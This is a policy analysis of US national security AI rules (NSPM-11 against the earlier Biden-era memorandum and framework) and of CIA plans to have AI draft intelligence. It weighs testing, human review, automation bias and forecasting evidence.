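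Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, separates two questions in this dispute: who controls a system once it is in use, and what the government may lawfully do with it. NSPM-11 gives that control to the government. No company or adversary may be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that national security staff depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, which allow an agency to keep using a supplier the government no longer favours. The one-year waivers in 2024 instead relaxed safety practices.

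The ban addresses reliability in the sense of availability. It also helps with accuracy, because earlier test results become unreliable when a supplier quietly changes its model. The government's right to approve changes gives testers a chance to repeat their tests.

But switching a model off can also be a safety measure. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would need approval before withdrawing the model, so agencies would have to answer requests quickly, even at night.

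Parts of the NSA briefly lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 because of an export-control dispute between the company and the administration, and regained it when the administration lifted its restrictions, according to Defense One. The episode did not prompt the ban, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 four days after Trump signed NSPM-11. The ban, like any contract clause about suppliers, would not have prevented the loss. A second supplier might have helped, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to prepare to take on models from several. That goal is in some tension with the power to exclude companies, and Horowitz asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading developer.

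### Does delay cost more than error?

Biden and Trump both argued that slow adoption would help foreign rivals. NSPM-11 adds that those rivals use AI with little regard for human oversight, and it orders changes to purchasing so that national security staff have models at least as strong as the public's. Opponents fear that rapid adoption will also harm people. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush was leaving Americans exposed.

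Neither memorandum estimates how much harm delay or error would cause, and the answer probably differs from one use to another. Suppose an agency intercepts 10,000 messages a week and its staff can read 1,000. A model that summarises all of them and gets 2 percent wrong would produce 200 bad summaries, but without it 9,000 messages would go unread. Waiting a year for a better model would be a serious loss, provided that analysts check the original messages before relying on anything important. By contrast, trained people can already estimate casualties before a strike, so the main gain from AI there is speed, and nobody can reverse a mistake once the weapon has hit.

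This favours sorting uses by risk, as the 2024 Framework did. The best objection is that sorting also takes time. Staff have to write assessments and find reviewers even for systems that turn out to be harmless, and a single official has to sign each waiver. Evidence of how much time this took in practice is missing. The White House fact sheet gives no example of a useful system that the old rules held up, and it mentions that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force then, so the rules may have slowed those agreements but did not prevent them.

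Small Wars Journal pointed out that the new approach assumes agencies can work on speed and safety at the same time, whereas the old rules required them to pass each safety check before moving on. That could work well for the backlog of messages, because an agency can give the tool to a few analysts, count its mistakes and expand its use as results come in. Biden's Framework had also encouraged pilots and limited releases for the last stage of testing.

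### Can agencies test what they must adopt?

Nguyen offers the fullest defence of testing inside government. He argues that the United States depends on models it did not design and cannot replicate, so it must build its own means of deciding when to trust them. The means he lists are independent evaluation, standard methods, a dedicated test range, and the staff and computers to run them. Agencies can use secret material in such tests, and they know what their analysts need, which outside laboratories usually do not.

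He contrasts this with Biden's approach, which relied on voluntary testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body. The contrast is partly right. NSM-25 gave that body the lead in unclassified safety testing but left agencies to evaluate models for their own national security use. Agencies were therefore already responsible for testing what matters to an analyst, whether a model is good enough for the job.

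A bigger problem is that the demand for models "without delay" applied from June 5, while the common testing methods were not due for White House review until October. NSPM-11 mentions the test range only as part of a plan for computing facilities, and building it depends on money from Congress. Agencies could use their existing methods in the meantime, but Nguyen himself writes that a standard "is only as good as the means to verify it".

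Good testing also takes a lot of work. If testers check 300 summaries and find no invented dates, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need roughly 3,000 summaries without an invented date, and somebody would have to compare each one with its source messages. The result applies only to similar messages and to that version of the model. An agency with four suppliers that each release three versions a year would have to repeat the test twelve times a year, or accept weaker evidence for some versions.

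Independent evaluation is harder to secure than staff time. NSPM-11 makes agency heads responsible both for adopting models quickly and for assuring that they work, so when a model fails a test, the agency head also misses an adoption target. The 2024 Framework partly addressed this conflict by asking for a reviewer who had not helped develop the system. Nguyen expects independent evaluation under the new rules as well, but the memorandum does not require it. The testing methods could add that requirement. The officials who review the methods may also decide that parts should stay classified, and people outside government could not then check whether the tests measure accuracy at all.

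## The CIA's position: AI drafts, the analyst answers for it

CIA officials have talked less in public about testing models than about the analyst who reads a model's output and decides whether to use it. They have promised since 2023 that people will stay in charge. That promise matters more now because their plans for the models have since grown from suggesting ideas and summarising news to drafting the main conclusions of an assessment.

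### The "crazy drunk friend"

Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, advised officials at a cybersecurity conference in September 2023 to treat generative AI as a "crazy drunk friend" and not as an infallible oracle, according to Breaking Defense's *Treat AI as your 'crazy drunk friend,' not like 'peanut butter'* (2023). He thought a strange answer, even a wrong one, could help experts look at a problem differently, since someone who has studied one country's navy for twenty years may suffer from what he called "conceptual blindness". He considered AI "absolutely fantastic" at finding patterns in large amounts of data, but expected it to have serious difficulty with work that needed precision.

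Bajak (2024), in *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, asked Mulchandani the following May to explain the comparison. He answered that the models work with probabilities and are prone to fabrication, which matters little in a poem, but that he would not yet use them for precise mathematics or to design an aeroplane. The mathematics example is out of date, since AI systems now prove new theorems. He was describing the models of that time, so his remark doesn't show how often current models hallucinate.

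The comparison suited brainstorming better than summarisation, which Mulchandani said was the CIA's main use of language models. A surprising answer may help an analyst who has run out of ideas, but a summary should match its sources.

The one tool he could discuss was Osiris, which, according to Ewbank (2024), the CIA's Open Source Enterprise developed and shared with the rest of the intelligence community. Bajak reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 organisations were using it by May 2024. It ran several companies' models on public and commercially available material, wrote annotated summaries and answered follow-up questions. The annotations limited the damage from a hallucination by giving analysts somewhere to start checking. The use of open material also helped, because an analyst can usually open a news article more easily than a secret cable. Mulchandani would not say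 whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

He told Bajak that analysts had to be able to explain "with full certainty" the data they cited and how they reached their conclusions. Asked about deception by adversaries, he said that people judged how important incoming information and its human sources were, and that the agency did not use machines to replicate that work.

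### "Coworkers" and "smart risks"

The emphasis had shifted by May 2025. That month, Lakshmi Raman, director of the CIA's AI office, called AI a "strategic necessity" and warned that adversaries were moving quickly, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025).

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described the agency's AI work and plans on April 9, 2026, at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. The agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Ellis said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he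 said, but it would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

These tasks carry different risks. When a model checks a draft that a person wrote, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and a missed fault leaves the draft no worse. A model could easily flag a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence, which Directive 203 forbids. Drafting key judgments is riskier, because they are the main conclusions of an assessment and a busy reader may read nothing else. An analyst who starts from a model's version may spend the available time improving its wording and never form a separate view of the evidence. Ellis's distinction between drafting and thinking is therefore hard to maintain, because analysts often work out what they believe by writing it down.

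John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, argued for adopting technology faster at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on June 30, 2026. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He argued that no approach to new technology is free of risk, so waiting for one would only cause delay. Acquiring new technology had taken as long as 24 months, plus at least nine for a security assessment, and he wanted to complete most acquisitions within six. He also said that "only people can decide which path to follow".

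Ratcliffe is right that waiting has drawbacks, but correcting an error requires somebody to notice it. A software crash is easy to notice, but when an assessment misjudges what a foreign government intends, the evidence may not arrive for years, if ever, and several other assessments may cite the mistaken one in the meantime. Ratcliffe does not explain in his prepared text how the CIA would find such mistakes. ODNI's John Beieler raised this worry in 2024, when he told Bajak that he did not want agencies to deploy a model quickly and discover two or three years later that it had an effect nobody anticipated.

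Parts of the CIA's position have hardly changed. Mulchandani, Ellis and Ratcliffe all reserved decisions for people. Mulchandani and Ellis both wanted several suppliers, but for different reasons. In 2024 Mulchandani pointed out that rival models kept overtaking one another, and in 2026 Ellis said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it. The agency's plans for using the models have changed more. Mulchandani described analysts who read a summary and then looked into the details themselves, while Ellis described classified software that would help write the conclusions.

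### What was the first AI-generated report?

Published accounts of the report that Ellis mentioned disagree on how much a person contributed. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's summary of the event, calls the report "AI-assisted". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* relays a Politico story that described it as fully autonomous. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went furthest, reporting that no human was involved. SCSP's wording is not more precise just because it organised the event, and a full transcript would be better evidence than any of these paraphrases.

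The accounts also leave the date and the type of report uncertain. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* dates the report to 2025, while Government Executive says the agency produced it "recently". Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), one attendee's enthusiastic account, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. No other account mentions that directorate. If the attendee was right, the document may have been a field report, which passes on what a source said, rather than finished intelligence.

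The 2024 Framework was still formally in force when Ellis spoke, and two of its rules could have applied. One required a warning to readers on any report or analysis "based solely on AI outputs", and the other required extra safeguards for high-impact uses.

| If the document was | Did it need a warning? | Did it need the high-impact safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| a trial that never left the project team | No | Probably not |
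| a field report that went out with no human check | Yes | Only if it became a principal basis for a decision with serious risks |
| finished intelligence that went out with no human check | Yes | Yes |
| finished intelligence that an analyst checked against its sources | No | Probably not |
| finished intelligence that an analyst skimmed and approved | Unclear | Unclear |

A sensible test of whether a report is based "solely" on AI is whether a person assessed the collected material before the report went out. The CIA could dispute the second and third rows by arguing that a report built on real cables is based on the cables and not "solely" on AI. But the rule would then cover almost nothing, since nearly every AI-written report draws on some collected material.

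Most of the answer therefore depends on four undisclosed facts: what a person did to the text, who received it, whether it was finished intelligence, and whether anyone based a serious decision on it. The answer on safeguards could also depend on when the report was written and whether the CIA's Chief AI Officer waived any of the minimum practices. Agencies had until April 22, 2025 to begin those practices, so a report from early 2025 might predate them. The public record is therefore not enough to determine whether the CIA complied with the Framework.

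Suppose the report covered the twenty intercepted messages about machine parts and contained the invented delivery date of March 14. A warning would have told the reader that no person had vouched for the date, so a careful reader could have asked to see the message. The safeguards would have required the CIA to work out how to measure and limit such errors before using the model. Without an error rate, a reader who saw the warning would not know how suspicious to be.

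Under NSPM-11 alone, the CIA could send out the same report without a warning or a human editor. The agency would have to test the system and be able to monitor and correct it, and the CIA director would be accountable for its use. Insurance Journal (2026) noted that the memorandum did not directly address how much human involvement the use of AI requires. The other rules on human responsibility and disclosure are in Directive 505, to the extent it remains in force. Much of the assurance that a person will check the CIA's AI-written analysis therefore comes from its leaders' promises, which a future director could drop without violating NSPM-11.

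### Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

When an analyst has to answer for a draft, the agency knows whom to hold responsible, and the analyst has a reason to check it carefully. But even a careful analyst may miss mistakes.

The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* has published several articles on this problem, which express their authors' views, not agency policy. A professor at the National Intelligence University, who warned of authoritative-sounding errors in the June 2026 article, also argues that a model influences analysis before anyone reads a conclusion, because it affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider. A reviewer can check the claims in a draft but may not think of a hypothesis the model left out. She recommends that agencies label the AI's contribution, record the prompts, use several models and keep audit logs so that they can trace mistaken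 judgments. Her claim that AI "cannot think" is open to dispute, but her warning does not depend on it, because a more capable model would probably also make more persuasive mistakes.

According to SCSP, the CIA hopes that AI will free officers from routine sifting and leave them more time for mentoring. The professor fears instead that junior analysts will have fewer of the exchanges with mentors through which they learn to judge evidence. Both could happen, depending on how managers use the time saved. If she is right, the damage would appear slowly, as analysts who trained with AI replace the reviewers who learned the work before it arrived.

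In a September 2026 article, Martin argues that intelligence is a form of delegation. If so, an analyst who lets a model draft key judgments delegates part of the work again, and the president may not know about this second delegation. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published the same month, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, proposes new investments and policies and warns that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete "before it knows it". His warning is a reason to adopt AI, but it does not favour any particular way of checking it.

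Experiments outside intelligence give some idea of how well people check AI output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who saw unaltered recommendations.

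So trained professionals who were free to disregard bad advice still did worse when they received it. The average includes three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the other three was probably larger. The trial was small, though, and an agency would soon stop using a tool that was wrong half the time. No group worked without AI, so the result does not show that the doctors would have done better alone. But it is evidence against the idea that training and human sign-off are enough to guard against bad advice.

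Some errors are also harder to see than a wrong diagnosis. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated findings more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

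An intelligence summary could contain the same kind of error without any invented details. If one message mentions that customs officers delayed two crates in March, a model might write that customs officers delay the company's shipments. A reviewer looking for made-up dates would probably let the sentence through, because the source exists and the topic matches. Peters and Chin-Yee tested models from early 2025 and before, so their figures do not describe current models. An agency could run the same comparison on its own summaries today.

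A more accurate model will not necessarily reduce the number of errors that reach readers, because reviewers may catch fewer of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 percent of the claims in a model's drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors. Readers then receive 4 wrong claims in every 1,000. If a new model gets only 0.5 percent wrong, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch just 20 percent, readers still receive 4 in 1,000. An agency could measure how many errors its reviewers actually catch by planting known errors in drafts. CIA officials have not said in their public remarks whether the agency does this.

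Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, described a more cautious arrangement at the SCSP event. He wanted analysts to experiment broadly with AI without exposing policymakers to unrefined output, SCSP reported. This would let the CIA take Ratcliffe's risks where mistakes do less harm, but reviewers would still have to recognise when output is refined enough for policymakers.

### Good forecasts and faithful summaries

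Models have improved greatly since Mulchandani's comparison. Forecasting shows this well because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the two teams statistically tied on questions from May to August, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, down from 20 points a year earlier.

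The contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 percent certainty, Bajak reported. One correct forecast cannot show whether events that the system rates at 80 percent happen 80 percent of the time. A contest with many questions gives much stronger evidence because it can test this, and forecasters who claim too much certainty lose points.

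For an agency whose analysts must put probabilities on events, the results are a good reason to try the models. They do not show that a model uses its sources faithfully, because a contest of this kind scores only the probability. A model might put the chance that the machine parts arrive in March at 70 percent, mostly because similar shipments usually arrive on time, and then cite a message that does not exist to support the figure. If the parts arrive, it scores as well as a model that gave the same figure and quoted the messages correctly. Conversely, a model that accurately summarises twenty lies will help to produce a bad forecast.

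Public contests also differ from secret analysis in that their questions must have verifiable answers. Analysts often have to explain why a foreign leader made a decision, and later events may never show whether they were right. Readers can judge such an assessment only by its evidence and reasoning. An agency would therefore need two separate scores for its models, one that compares their probabilities with events and one that compares each sentence of their explanations with the sources.
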